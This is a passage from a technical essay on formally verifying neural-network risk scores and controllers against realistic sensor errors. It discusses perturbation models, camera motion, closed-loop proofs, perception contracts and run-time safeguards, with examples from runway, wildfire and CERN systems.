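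These limits are easier to use than a noise tolerance of 0.06. A technician can measure a gain or look it up in a data sheet, and can use the drift limit to set a recalibration date. The last row also shows that the network can tolerate some kinds of very large error. A sensor stuck at 0.3 in a room at 0.9 is wrong by 0.6, but the gas reading is still enough to set off the alarm.

### Brightness and contrast on a runway

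For a camera, a change in brightness is a bias shared by all pixels, and a change in contrast is a gain error around a mean value. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, checked a prototype from Airbus against both changes. The network receives a 32 × 32-pixel greyscale image, cut from video that aircraft recorded on the ground, and decides whether it shows an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or nothing. It has about 8,000 ReLU units and classifies 85.3% of the test images correctly. It compares four scores with each other instead of one score with τ, but the perturbation models would be the same for a risk score.

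Each perturbation model is one extra layer in front of the network. If v is the recorded value of a pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, the layer computes:

- brightness: v + b, with b between −β and β
- contrast: μ + c·(v − μ), with c between 1 − γ and 1 + γ and μ fixed at 0.2585

The variables b and c are the same for all 1,024 pixels. For comparison, the team checked an ordinary noise box, in which every pixel varies separately by up to ε. The table shows the share of correctly classified images for which the verifier Marabou proved the decision stays the same.

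| β, γ or ε | Brightness | Contrast | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | – | – | 21% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 96% | 1.3% |
| 0.2 | 95% | 93% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 73% | – |
| 0.9 | – | 21% | – |

The row for 0.1 is strong evidence that a box covers too much. In the brightness check and the noise check, no pixel changes by more than 0.1, and every image in the first check is also in the second. Yet the share of proofs falls from 98% to 1.3%. This isn't just a failure to find proofs, because Marabou found counterexamples for 829 of the 1,097 images in the noise check. In nearly all of them, the damage must come from patterns that a change in lighting can't produce. (The contrast column uses a slightly larger set of 1,145 images, and γ is a factor, so the same number means a smaller change for most pixels.)

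Elboher and colleagues find the result somewhat reassuring because outdoor lighting is unpredictable, whereas engineers can partly reduce noise by filtering and by knowing their camera. But every real image contains some noise, which a proof about brightness alone doesn't cover. Brightness and noise are both added to the pixel value, so they are easy to check together. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, 18% of these combined checks end in a proof. Contrast multiplies the pixel value, so combining it with noise would again create a product of unknowns, and the team left that for later.

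Testing a grid of combined values for β and ε requires many checks. Because the boxes are nested, the team inferred 59% of the results without running the verifier.

### Blur in a wildfire detector

The veriFIRE project, a collaboration between Elbit Systems and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, applies the same construction to a real risk score and a fixed τ. Refaeli and colleagues describe a two-stage detector. The first network scans infrared images from an aircraft and cuts out suspicious spots. For each spot, the second network takes two frames of 25 × 25 pixels, an earlier one without fire and the current one, and computes the confidence score. It has 92,481 parameters, most of them in three convolutional layers.

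The team ran the detector on extensive flight recordings without fires and used the scores to set τ so that the average false-alarm rate met the operational requirement. This limits false alarms only on average. They then used random simulations to find the lowest fire intensity, I0, that the classifier detected satisfactorily. The formal check with τ concerns missed fires.

Two properties were natural candidates for proof. The first is that a brighter fire should not get a lower score. The perturbation model is a single layer that adds a fire pattern, multiplied by s, to the current frame of a recorded background:

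- g(s) = background + s · fire pattern, with s from 1 to 2
- the property is f(g(s)) ≥ f(g(1))

The right-hand side is the original fire's score, which the team computes in advance, so each query still compares a score with a fixed number. If that score is above τ, a proof guarantees that the detector also finds every brighter version of the fire, up to twice the original intensity.

The second property concerns blur. An early fire seen from a long distance is smaller than a pixel, so its image depends mainly on the optics, which spread its energy over a patch of 5 × 5 pixels. The spread differs slightly from one sensor to the next. Four parameters describe the patch:

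- x and y, the position of the fire within the central pixel, each from −0.5 to 0.5
- σ, the width of the blur, over the range that manufacturing allows
- I, the intensity of the fire, from I0 to an upper limit I1

The limits for σ and I are confidential. The sensor's manufacturer supplies a function that computes the 25 pixel values from x, y and σ, but it comes from a simulation and uses operations that verifiers don't support, so the team trained a small 18,521-parameter network to copy both the function and the multiplication by I. A fixed layer adds the patch to a recorded background, and the classifier computes the score. The property to verify is that the score is at least τ for all allowed values of x, y, σ and I.

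The verifier α,β-CROWN ran one query of each kind per background.

| | Intensity | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters that vary | 1 | 4 |
| Proved | 1,134 (56%) | 548 (27%) |
| Counterexample found | 877 (44%) | 212 (11%) |
| Timed out | 0 | 1,251 (62%), after four hours |
| Average time for a proof | 237 s | 8,014 s |
| Average time for a counterexample | 212 s | 44 s |

Refaeli and colleagues list 1,698 blur queries in their set-up but 2,011 in their results. The outcomes add up to 2,011, so that is probably the right figure. Their average of 2,188 seconds per blur query also fits 2,011, but only if timeouts count as zero seconds. If each timeout counts as four hours, the average is about three hours.

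Most of the 877 counterexamples for intensity may be harmless. A counterexample here means only that the score dips below its starting value somewhere, perhaps very slightly and still far above τ. The 212 counterexamples for blur are more serious. In each, the score falls below τ, so the detector would miss a fire at least as bright as I0, the intensity that had seemed satisfactory in random simulations. The team examines the counterexamples to find which backgrounds cause the failures, and uses them to choose new training data.

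The 1,251 timeouts are harder to interpret. When the verifier found counterexamples, it found them quickly, so many of the undecided properties may well be true. But they remain unproved, and one of those cases could still be a missed fire.

### Why four parameters are harder than one

A verifier can divide the range of one parameter into ten intervals and bound the score on each. Dividing four parameters the same way produces 10,000 boxes, and a hundred intervals per parameter would produce 100 million. This growth is probably the main reason for the timeouts, since both checks use the same classifier and the blur queries had more computing power. The blur queries had a graphics processor and four hours each, while the intensity queries had one ordinary processor.

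The perturbation model also adds difficulty. The intensity layer is linear, so the verifier handles it without error. The copy of the blur function has 256 hidden units, and the approximation error from each undecided unit carries over into the classifier's bounds. Margins don't explain the difference. The intensity property has no margin at s = 1, where the score equals its limit, yet α,β-CROWN still settled every query within five minutes.

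Four parameters are still far fewer than the 25 pixels they control, or the 1,250 pixels in the two frames. Four are enough because the background stays fixed. Each of the 548 proofs therefore applies only to one recorded background, not to other landscapes or to new noise in the same landscape.

### Moving the camera

Blur, brightness and contrast change pixel values in place. A moving camera shifts the whole image, which changes many pixels at once in a complicated way. For flat surfaces, such as a road sign or a runway, geometry gives an exact formula for the shift. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) use this formula instead of a learned copy in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*.

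A homography is the map between two views of the same flat surface. It is a 3 × 3 matrix:

H = K · (R − t·nᵀ/d) · K⁻¹

Here K contains the camera's focal length and image centre, R is the camera's rotation, t is its change of position, and n and d give the direction and distance of the surface. When the camera only turns, t is zero and the formula no longer depends on the surface, so the result is exact even for scenes that aren't flat. With a focal length of 100 pixels, a sideways turn of 5° moves the centre of the view by 100 · tan 5° ≈ 8.7 pixels.

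The method turns this formula into something a verifier can use:

1. For each pixel of the new image, find the matching point in the original and interpolate between the neighbouring pixels. This gives the pixel's value as a function of the camera's motion.
2. Fit straight lines above and below that curve, using a number of sample points.
3. Calculate how far the curve could cross the lines between the samples, and shift the lines outwards by that distance.
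4. Give the lines to the verifier as limits on each pixel.

The third step makes the limits reliable by using a bound on how steeply the curve can rise. Suppose a pixel's value is 0.5 at one angle and 0.6 at an angle 0.1° further on, and it can't change by more than 2 per degree. Then between the two angles it is at most 0.55 + 2 × 0.1/2 = 0.65. If that limit is too loose, the program samples another angle between them.

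The limits depend on the camera's motion, so they keep the pixels linked. MetaRoom, an older benchmark for camera motion, gives the verifier only the lowest and highest value of each pixel, so the pixels can vary independently within their ranges. Kaulen and colleagues report that the best tools settled nearly all of its 100 problems in 2025. However, its camera movements are only on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre.

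Durand and colleagues tested networks from the verification competition against camera rotations of up to 5° and movements of up to a metre, using 100 images per dataset. On handwritten digits, the decision provably stayed the same for 61% of images when the camera rolled, 25% when it turned sideways and 5% when it tilted up or down. On traffic signs, the figure was 0% for every motion, although 178 of those 600 checks timed out. Networks trained against worst-case noise were also vulnerable, so resistance to a noise box doesn't necessarily carry over to camera motion.

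The team also tested a classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible. They could certify only 16% of the test images for movements of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1°. An aircraft on approach covers 10 cm in a few thousandths of a second. The classifier doesn't necessarily fail on an uncertified image, because the lines allow slightly more variation than the real motion produces, but these percentages are too low to support any safety claim.

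Even with exact geometry, the method has to make up some pixels, because turning the camera brings in parts of the scene that were outside the original image. It fills these areas with black or with a copy of nearby pixels. On one dataset of everyday objects, filling them with a mirror image instead of black raised the certified share from 34% to 42% for turns of up to 2.5°. The formula also assumes that nothing blocks the view of the surface.

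### Learning the perturbation from examples

No formula exists for fog or snow, so Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, learn g from pairs of images, one clean and one changed. Their generative model G takes a clean image and a short list of numbers z, and produces a changed version. The check covers all images that G can produce from one clean image when z is within a distance δ of zero.

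The main technical difficulty was the last layer of G, which uses a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, to keep each pixel between 0 and 1. Straight lines fit the sigmoid poorly, and the errors add up over 784 pixels. The team first runs the verifier with straight lines. If it returns a counterexample that the real sigmoid rules out, they add a bent line that excludes that point and run the verifier again. On handwritten digits, this increased the largest provable δ by 5% to 13% over the same verifier without the bent lines.

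The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified images the method could certify. All rows use handwritten digits except fog, which uses photographs of objects.

| Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| Blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| Scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Shear (slanting the image) | 76 | 4 | 0 |
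| Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

As with the runway classifier, changes in brightness and contrast do little harm. Changes that move the content of the image are much harder to certify, which agrees with the results for camera motion. However, δ has no physical unit, and its meaning depends on the image and on the generative model. Engineers can't look up the δ that corresponds to fog, as they could an amplifier's gain, so it's hard to say which column matters in practice.

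Knowing the likely change in advance makes training much more effective. For shear with δ = 0.1, Wu and colleagues certified 62% of images for an ordinary network and 87% for one whose training included generated examples of the change. Test accuracy did not reliably predict the share of images certified. Networks trained with two other methods were 79% and 80% accurate on sheared images, but their certified shares were 37% and 74%.

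The shear model is also a standard test for verifiers. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) describes the benchmark, which joins the generative model and a digit classifier into one network. Kaulen and colleagues report that three tools solved all 72 problems in 2025, proving 65 and finding counterexamples for the other 7.

A generative model can also take physical parameters as inputs. In another benchmark from the same competition, the generator draws the camera view of a taxiing aircraft from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent the surroundings. A controller then steers using that image. The property to verify is that the steering command stays within a band around a simple linear formula. Six of the seven tools solved all 60 problems, and 59 of the properties were true. A verifier can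 evidently handle a generator and a controller together when there are only four inputs.

### Errors in the perturbation model

The main objection to this approach is that the guarantee depends on how accurate g is. If g is wrong, the proof applies to readings that the sensor doesn't produce.

Leaving real readings out of g is more dangerous than including unrealistic ones. If g includes unrealistic readings, the verifier may return an unrealistic counterexample, which an engineer can inspect and reject, but if real readings are missing, it may return a proof, with no counterexample to inspect. For instance, the example network's score stays at or below 0.38 for all gain errors up to 10%, but if the sensor also has a bias of 0.10 that g omits, the score can reach 0.58 in a normal room.

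Wu and colleagues accept this limitation and suggest that people inspect both the generated images and the counterexamples. Even a counterexample is sometimes ambiguous. In one benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues describe, a generator produces an image of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The estimate must stay close to the requested distance, but in 12 of 21 problems it did not. You can't tell from the numbers alone whether the generator drew the vehicle in the wrong place or the second network misjudged the distance.

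The wildfire project is in a better position, because the manufacturer's blur function gives the right answer for any parameter values. Refaeli and colleagues compared their copy with it on samples they had not used for training. The error was below the sensor's noise floor, the level of its weakest noise, and they conclude that it is negligible. The manufacturer had also validated the function in the laboratory, but that does not establish whether it still fits a sensor after years in the field.

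This answer is reasonable engineering, but it leaves two gaps in the proof. The first is that held-out data are a sample, so the copy could still be wrong between the points the team tried. The team used a verifier because sampling can miss violations, so it's odd to rely on sampling here. The team plans to verify the blur network later.

The second gap is that the blur queries don't check whether the classifier tolerates the noise, and an error smaller than the noise is harmless only if it does. The queries add a computed patch to a fixed background and allow for no further error. If the lowest score in a proof is barely above τ, even a tiny error in the patch could push the real score below τ.

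Both gaps would close if the team could prove a limit δ on the copy's error and include that error in the query. The readings would then be g(p) + e, where each part of e lies between −δ and δ. On the example network with gain errors of up to 10%, the highest score becomes 0.38 + 2δ, so the property still holds for any further error in the temperature reading of up to 0.02. This combines the physical model with a small noise box that only has to cover the model's error. For the wildfire detector, it would add 25 unknowns, one for each pixel of the patch, to queries that already time out 62% of the time. Proving that the score stays above τ by a margin large enough to absorb the error might take less computation.

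A model of fog can't be compared with an exact function, so its error is harder to limit. Wu and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem that a well-trained generative model can, with high probability, come close to any real changed image. They warn that the theorem's conditions may not hold in practice. It also guarantees only a close match, so a strict proof would need an extra allowance for error here too. Better data would help, but recording the same street in clear weather and in fog is expensive.

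## The case for guaranteeing the whole system instead of the score

Whether a score on the wrong side of τ leads to harm depends on what the machine does next and how quickly conditions change. A long run of correct scores can also end in an accident. On the whole-system view, a guarantee should therefore cover what happens over time.

Suppose the example network controls a cooling fan instead of a siren. It takes one reading a minute, and the fan runs for the next minute if the score exceeds 0.42. The temperature falls by 0.03 a minute with the fan on and rises by 0.02 a minute with it off. The temperature must never exceed 0.5. At a gas level of 0.3, the fan comes on once the temperature passes 0.46, so a room that starts below 0.46 never gets hotter than 0.48.

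If a single bad reading keeps the fan off for an extra minute, the temperature reaches 0.50 at most, and the error does no harm. But if the fan is so weak that the temperature rises by 0.01 a minute even with it running, a room at 0.48 reaches 0.51 in three minutes, even though every score is correct.

### Open and closed loops

An open-loop check, like the threshold checks in the earlier sections, concerns one input and one output. In a closed-loop check, the output affects the next input, as the fan affects the next temperature reading. The check therefore needs a model of the physical system under control, which engineers call the plant. In this example, the plant is the room with its fan.

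*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes two ways to check a closed loop. In the first, the verifier unrolls the loop by computing every state the system could be in after one step, feeding those states back into the network, and repeating this up to a time limit. The second, which can cover unlimited time, divides the possible states into a finite number of groups and works out which group can follow which.

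When a verifier unrolls a loop, its approximation errors accumulate, because the bounds from one step become the input to the next. Suppose the room starts between 0.45 and 0.47. Some of these temperatures switch the fan on and others don't. If the verifier loses track of which do, it has to allow for a fall of 0.03 from the bottom of the range and a rise of 0.02 from the top:

| Minutes | Bounds on the temperature |
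|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 to 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.42 to 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.39 to 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.15 to 0.67 |

The real temperature stays between 0.43 and 0.48, but after two minutes the upper bound is above 0.5, so the proof fails. Splitting the range at 0.46 solves the problem here. In a larger system, every step can require new splits, and their number can grow exponentially.

### The smallest noise that leads to an accident

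Krish, Mata and colleagues (2024), in *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems*, extend the idea of a noise tolerance to a closed loop. They look for the smallest sensor error that, if it can occur at every step, eventually drives the system into an unsafe state. Their method builds a tree of possible futures:

1. Put the starting state at the root, with one branch for each action the controller could take.
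2. For each branch, find the smallest sensor error that makes the network choose that action. The network's normal choice needs no error. For the others, find it by bisection with an ordinary open-loop verifier.
3. Rate each path by its largest single error, and always extend the path with the lowest rating.
4. Stop when that path reaches an unsafe state.

By then the search has exhausted every path with smaller errors, so no such path leads to an accident.

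In one example, a room starts at a temperature of 0.45 with a gas level of 0.3. The fan stays off without any sensor error, and the temperature rises to 0.47. The sensor then has to read 0.01 too low for the fan to stay off. The temperature rises to 0.49, where an error of 0.03 keeps the fan off again, and then to 0.51. The path's rating is 0.03, and no path from this start has a lower rating.

The team's main example is ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system. Searching backwards from a collision to a safe starting point is more efficient here because there are far fewer collision states than safe ones. The smallest error that led to a collision was 0.63% of each input's range. With errors in only one of the angles, it was about 5°, or 1.4% of that angle's range. For another network, which keeps an aircraft in formation, it took much larger errors of 7.1% to cause a collision.

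No accident in any of the four systems the team studied came from an error at just one step. In the two aircraft systems, most accidents needed errors in more than three quarters of the steps. This suggests that persistent errors such as bias are more dangerous than an occasional bad reading. But the method tends to find many small errors rather than one large one, so a single large error might still be enough to cause an accident.

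The method works only for controllers that choose from a short list of actions. The formation controller originally set its rudder and throttle continuously, so the team trained a version that chooses from 16 combinations of the two. With 16 choices at each step, there are about a trillion possible paths over ten steps. When the team replayed the harmful readings on the original controller, the aircraft came close but did not collide.

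Each guarantee also covers only one starting state. Krish and colleagues had to sample starting states to look for the most vulnerable one for ACAS Xu, and their guided search found one with a minimum of 0.65% but missed the one with 0.63%.

### Perception contracts

Many systems estimate their position from camera images, using networks too large for this kind of search. With a perception contract, engineers first determine how accurate the perception must be for the system to stay safe, then test whether it is that accurate.

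In the room with the fan, the first part takes a few lines. Whatever the gas sensor reads, the score is at least 2·(temperature reading) − 0.5, so:

- the fan runs whenever the reading is above 0.46
- if the sensor never reads more than 0.02 too low, the fan runs whenever the true temperature is above 0.48
- from 0.48 or below, one minute of heating leads to 0.50 at most

Under the contract, the temperature reading must therefore never be more than 0.02 too low. A constant bias of that size is as harmless as random noise. The sensor error and the heating per minute may add up to at most 0.04, so a plant that heats more slowly can tolerate a larger sensor error.

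*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines a contract as a set M(x) of permitted readings for each true state x, with two conditions. *Correctness* means that the system stays safe whichever permitted readings it receives. *Conformance* means that the real perception system produces only permitted readings. An earlier version of the idea, in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), starts from a controller that is already safe with true values, which is the noise-free check applied to the whole system.

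Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) compares a contract to a speedometer that is never wrong by more than 5 miles per hour. A driver can avoid speeding by keeping the needle at least 5 miles per hour below the limit.

The team applied its method to an automated landing system that guides aircraft from 2,300 metres out to the runway. The algorithm narrows the range of lighting and approach conditions until it can prove that the landing is safe or finds a counterexample. The results can also reveal risky conditions, such as a low sun. According to Quanta Magazine, the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing these guarantees in early 2024 for landing drones on an aircraft carrier, and Boeing planned a test on an experimental aeroplane.

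Conformance is the weaker half of the guarantee because it rests on samples. If a share p̂ of n independent samples meets the contract, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true share p satisfies:

p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For 95% confidence and a gap of one percentage point, this takes about 15,000 samples. Even at 99% conformance, the chance that a hundred independent readings all meet the contract is only 37%. A reading that breaks the contract doesn't necessarily cause an accident, but the proof no longer applies. The formula also requires the contract to be fixed in advance, but the algorithm fits it to the same samples, so a strict guarantee would need fresh ones.

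*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses contracts while the system runs. Its method computes which true states could have produced a reading and acts on the riskiest one. If the sensor in the example may read up to 0.02 too low, a reading of 0.47 could mean a true value as high as 0.49, so the fan controller would use 0.49. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) similarly estimates the possible error from the perceived value.

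The researchers tested this on simulated cars that used a camera to follow another vehicle in different weather. The original system was unsafe in 45 scenarios, and the correction made 33 of them safe (73%). They suggest that the remaining failures occurred because a contract learned from data did not always include the true state. The corrected journeys took only 2.8% longer on average, so the cars were not simply braking all the time.

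### Unlimited time from a single step

The argument about the fan covers unlimited time by repeating a one-minute step. If the temperature is at most 0.5 now, it is at most 0.5 a minute later. The Vancomycert proof about drug doses has the same structure.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, turn this kind of argument into a general method called VerSAILLE. It starts from a control envelope, a rule that states which actions are safe in each state and leaves the choice between them open. For the room, the envelope could be:

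- above 0.48, the fan must run
- at 0.48 or below, it may run or not

An engineer first proves that any controller that stays within the envelope keeps the system safe forever. A program then translates the envelope into a formula about the network's inputs and outputs, and a verifier checks whether the network satisfies it. In the example, the formula is an ordinary threshold property that requires the score to exceed 0.42 at every gas level and every temperature above 0.48 and up to 0.5. The score is always above 0.46 in this range, so the property holds.

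The team's main example is a car that approaches another from behind. Its envelope always allows full braking, and allows other accelerations only when a collision would remain avoidable. Within those limits, the network can learn to save energy or keep the ride comfortable. The guarantee holds for a trip of any length, which matters because a proof that covers only five seconds is of little use to a driver.

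The conditions in such envelopes are often not linear. For example, braking distance grows with the square of the speed. Most verifiers accept only linear conditions, so Teuber and colleagues approximate the curved conditions with linear ones, give these to an ordinary verifier, and check any counterexamples against the exact formula. For a system that avoids collisions by climbing or descending, they proved safety with no time limit in some scenarios and mapped the failures in others. The closed-loop tools in their comparison could not give such guarantees because of approximation errors.

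Another single-step approach uses a barrier function, which assigns a number to each state. If the number is low in every starting state, high in every unsafe one, and never rises past a limit from one step to the next, the system stays safe. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on writing these conditions as a query to the verifier. Someone still has to find the barrier function or the envelope, which is probably the hardest part for a new system.

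### The scale of closed-loop proofs in 2026

In *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code* (2023), Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues checked a preliminary neural network for a cooling tower of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The network sets the tower's operating mode and fan speed based on three temperatures. Although it has only four hidden layers of eight units, its outputs violated some sensible rules, including that the fan must run at 60% to 100% of full speed in ventilation mode and that the tower should stay in that mode when all temperatures rise.

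The verifier nnenum took less than a second for each kind of property it could check, but it couldn't check properties involving both the mode and the fan speed. A more flexible tool could check all the properties but often took more than an hour. Rounding temperatures to one decimal place left only 273,921 possible inputs, so Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also tested every one, in under five minutes. All these checks were open-loop, and the team left closed-loop properties for later.

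Fink, Adiego and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, review the methods available for such systems and conclude that none covers every use. They also note that IEC 61511, the safety standard for the process industry, does not yet consider neural networks in safety systems.

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition that measures progress on closed loops. The 2026 competition had four tools and the same 12 benchmarks as the year before. Some of the results from *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) appear below. Times are for successful proofs, and a dash means the tool reported no result.

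| Task | Period covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s | 0.1 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | Not proved | – |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s | 33 s |
| Quadrotor (a small drone) | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | Not proved | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | Not proved | – | Not proved | – |

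The networks have at most a thousand units and five hidden layers, far fewer than the largest networks in the open-loop competition. The proofs also cover only seconds of operation. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting states into 1,024 parts, and JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting range a hundred times narrower in each direction. In the docking task, simulations look stable, but CORA's bounds grow until they are useless, as in the fan example.

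Training greatly affects how long verification takes. CORA needed 412 seconds for the standard navigation network, but only 2.3 seconds for one trained on whole sets of possible states. Otherwise there was little progress. Sasaki and colleagues report that JuliaReach became faster, but that the four tools proved and refuted essentially the same properties as in 2025.

### Safeguards at run time

A system can also check its readings and decisions while it runs. The simplest safeguard is a range check on the inputs. If a broken wire makes the temperature sensor read −0.2 in a room where both true values are 0.7, the score falls to 0 and no alarm sounds. A range check rejects that reading, though it would accept readings from a sensor stuck at 0.2. It can also detect readings outside the region that a proof covers.

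A second temperature sensor would reveal the stuck one. In a normal room at 0.4, the two readings differ by 0.2, so the fault shows up before any fire. A bias of 0.10 is harder to distinguish from noise. If each sensor has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, a limit of 0.08 on the difference gives about 17 false warnings an hour. Comparing one-minute averages reduces the noise in the difference to about 0.004, so a limit of 0.05 detects the bias reliably with almost no false warnings.

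With three sensors, the system can use the middle reading. Even if one sensor fails completely, the middle reading is at least as accurate as the worse of the two working sensors.

Comparing sensors doesn't help when they all make the same error. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) studies a network at CERN that helps align crystals used to deflect stray particles. The network uses two radiation monitors that respond to the same beam. In the paper's noise model, the disturbance common to both monitors can be five times as large as the separate noise in each.

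Another safeguard is to wait for several crossings in a row before sounding the alarm. In the room at x1 = 0.4 and x2 = 0.3, with the same sensor noise and one reading a second, a single reading has a 0.135% chance of giving a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the chance of two in a row is 0.00135², or about 1 in 550,000. The table also shows what happens when the temperature sensor has a bias of +0.10.

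| Crossings in a row | False alarms without bias | Chance of a false alarm at the first opportunity with bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 an hour | 97.7% |
| 2 | One every 6 days | 95.5% |
| 3 | One in 13 years | 93.3% |

The rule is very effective against independent noise but does almost nothing against bias, because bias puts the same error in the next reading. Slowly changing noise is nearly as bad. If successive errors have a correlation of 0.9, a second reading confirms about 45% of false crossings.

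The CERN study shows that such errors can persist. The network classifies overlapping stretches of the signal, so successive decisions share most of their data. Fink and colleagues found one small disturbance that changed the decision throughout a targeted part of a scan. They designed it for a single recording, so the result doesn't show how often this happens by chance.

Waiting for a second crossing also delays the response. For the siren the delay is only a second, and nearly every reading in the dangerous region crosses τ. But the fan's controller takes one reading a minute, so waiting lets the temperature reach 0.50 even with perfect sensors, which uses up the entire allowance for sensor error.

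The last safeguard is to hand over to a simple controller when a check fails. The formula that VerSAILLE derives from a control envelope can also run as a monitor that checks each action against the envelope before the machine carries it out. In the car example, full braking is always allowed, so it is a natural fallback. The safety proof then no longer depends on the network, but verifying the network still helps by showing that the car won't keep braking unnecessarily.

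The monitor also needs accurate readings, because if it uses the same biased sensor as the network, it will miss the errors the bias causes. An alarm also has no fallback as convenient as braking, because sounding the siren at every doubtful reading would bring back the false alarms.

### Assumptions about the plant

A closed-loop proof can be wrong about the real system even if its assumptions about the network and sensors hold exactly, because the plant model may be wrong. In one ARCH-COMP example of how much this matters, a network balances a pendulum and updates its command every 0.05 seconds. Three tools proved that it meets its requirement. The fourth, immrax, which models the command as changing continuously, found a violation.

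The other example is a collision-avoidance network that advises a pilot to climb or descend. For one initial rate of descent, two of the tools proved the system safe if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, but found a violation with the same network if the pilot always chooses the worst one.

Supporters of the whole-system view can reply that a guarantee about the score alone still depends on these assumptions without stating them. With the weak fan, the room could overheat even if the network satisfied every threshold property. A plant model at least gives the engineer something to measure, such as how fast the room heats up.

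The model doesn't have to be exact either. The proof for the fan still holds if the heating varies between 0 and 0.02 a minute, and it requires only that the fan stop the temperature from rising. Engineers can often find safe limits by measurement for physical systems like this one or a car's brakes. Finding them is much harder when the alarm only warns people, because the plant then includes a crew that may be asleep or may have stopped trusting the alarm. A guarantee about the score may then be the most anyone can prove.

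## Do the checked ranges contain what real sensors produce?

Every guarantee about a risk score has the form "if the readings lie in this set, the score stays on the required side of τ". A verifier can prove that conditional statement but not that real readings lie in the set, because that depends on the sensors and where they are installed. The five views disagree mostly about the "if" condition, and each relies on a different one.

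| Guarantee for the example alarm or fan | Condition on the readings | One way to break the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Proof for the normal region | Both lie between 0.2 and 0.4 | The temperature sensor reads 0.10 too high in a room at 0.4 |
| Noise tolerance | Each is within 0.06 of the true value | A sensor sticks |
| Five false alarms an hour in a room at 0.4 | Errors are independent and Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.02 | The standard deviation rises to 0.03, which gives 82 false alarms an hour |
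| Proof with a sensor model | The gain error is at most 10% and there is no other error | The sensor also has a bias of 0.10 |
| Contract for the fan | The temperature is never more than 0.02 too low | Dust insulates the sensor and it reads 0.05 too low |

As in the noise-box bound on false alarms, the chance of a wrong crossing is at most the chance that a reading leaves the checked set. A faster verifier lowers that bound only if it can also prove the property for a larger set. If nobody has measured how often readings leave the set, there is no bound.

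### Where the ranges come from

Verification studies often take their ε from earlier ones. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues check classifiers of handwritten digits at ε = 0.03 and 0.05 because the verification competition used those values. These are about 8 and 13 levels on a 256-level brightness scale. A shared ε makes verifiers easy to compare, but it is not based on any particular camera.

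To choose ε for a real alarm, an engineer would have to add up the sources of sensor error. Suppose calibration leaves an error of up to 0.01 in the temperature sensor, units differ by up to 0.02, noise rarely exceeds 0.015, and the sensor drifts by 0.001 a month. After m months the error can reach 0.045 + 0.001·m. A proof for ε = 0.05 then covers the sensor for 5 months, and a proof for ε = 0.06 covers it for 15. Bench tests of new sensors can supply the first three numbers. The drift rate, which determines how long the proof covers the sensor, has to be measured on sensors that have been exposed to heat, dust and damp in the field.

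A network that resists small arbitrary noise may not resist the variation that real sensors produce, so the choice of checked range matters. Durand and colleagues found that networks trained against worst-case noise were still vulnerable to camera motion. Among the six car controllers that Cleaveland and colleagues tested, the safest under the original noise was the riskiest under a model of real lidar. These results don't show that training against noise is useless, but an engineer can't use it as a substitute for finding out what the sensor does.

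### A warning device for pedestrians

*Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation for Pedestrian Navigation* (Tourki, Prevel et al., 2025) shows how a risk score behaves as its inputs get worse. The work uses NOA, a shoulder vest with three depth cameras that warns people with visual impairment about obstacles. The risk score comes from a probabilistic formula with tuned parameters, not a neural network, but as with a learned score, the alarm warns about an object when the score passes a threshold.

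The program computes the score by extending the paths of the user and the object in straight lines, with an uncertainty that grows over time. It uses the overlap between the two uncertain positions to estimate the chance of collision at each future moment. It then adds up these chances, giving less weight to moments that the user may never reach because a collision or an escape has come first. Tourki and colleagues compared the score with two simpler rules, one that warns when an object is close and one that warns when the predicted paths will soon bring it close. They measured accuracy as correct warnings divided by the total of correct, false and missed warnings, counted for each object in each video frame.

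| Source of the positions and velocities | Risk score | Time to contact | Distance | Risk score after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values from a simulator | 86.8% | 84.0% | 69.1% | 89.3% |
| Simulated cameras, objects outlined by the simulator | 73.0% | 75.8% | 68.9% | 80.6% |
| Simulated cameras, full vision program | 66.4% | 60.6% | 57.6% | 74.4% |
| Real cameras, objects outlined by hand | 28.5% | 48.9% | 36.6% | 70.5% |
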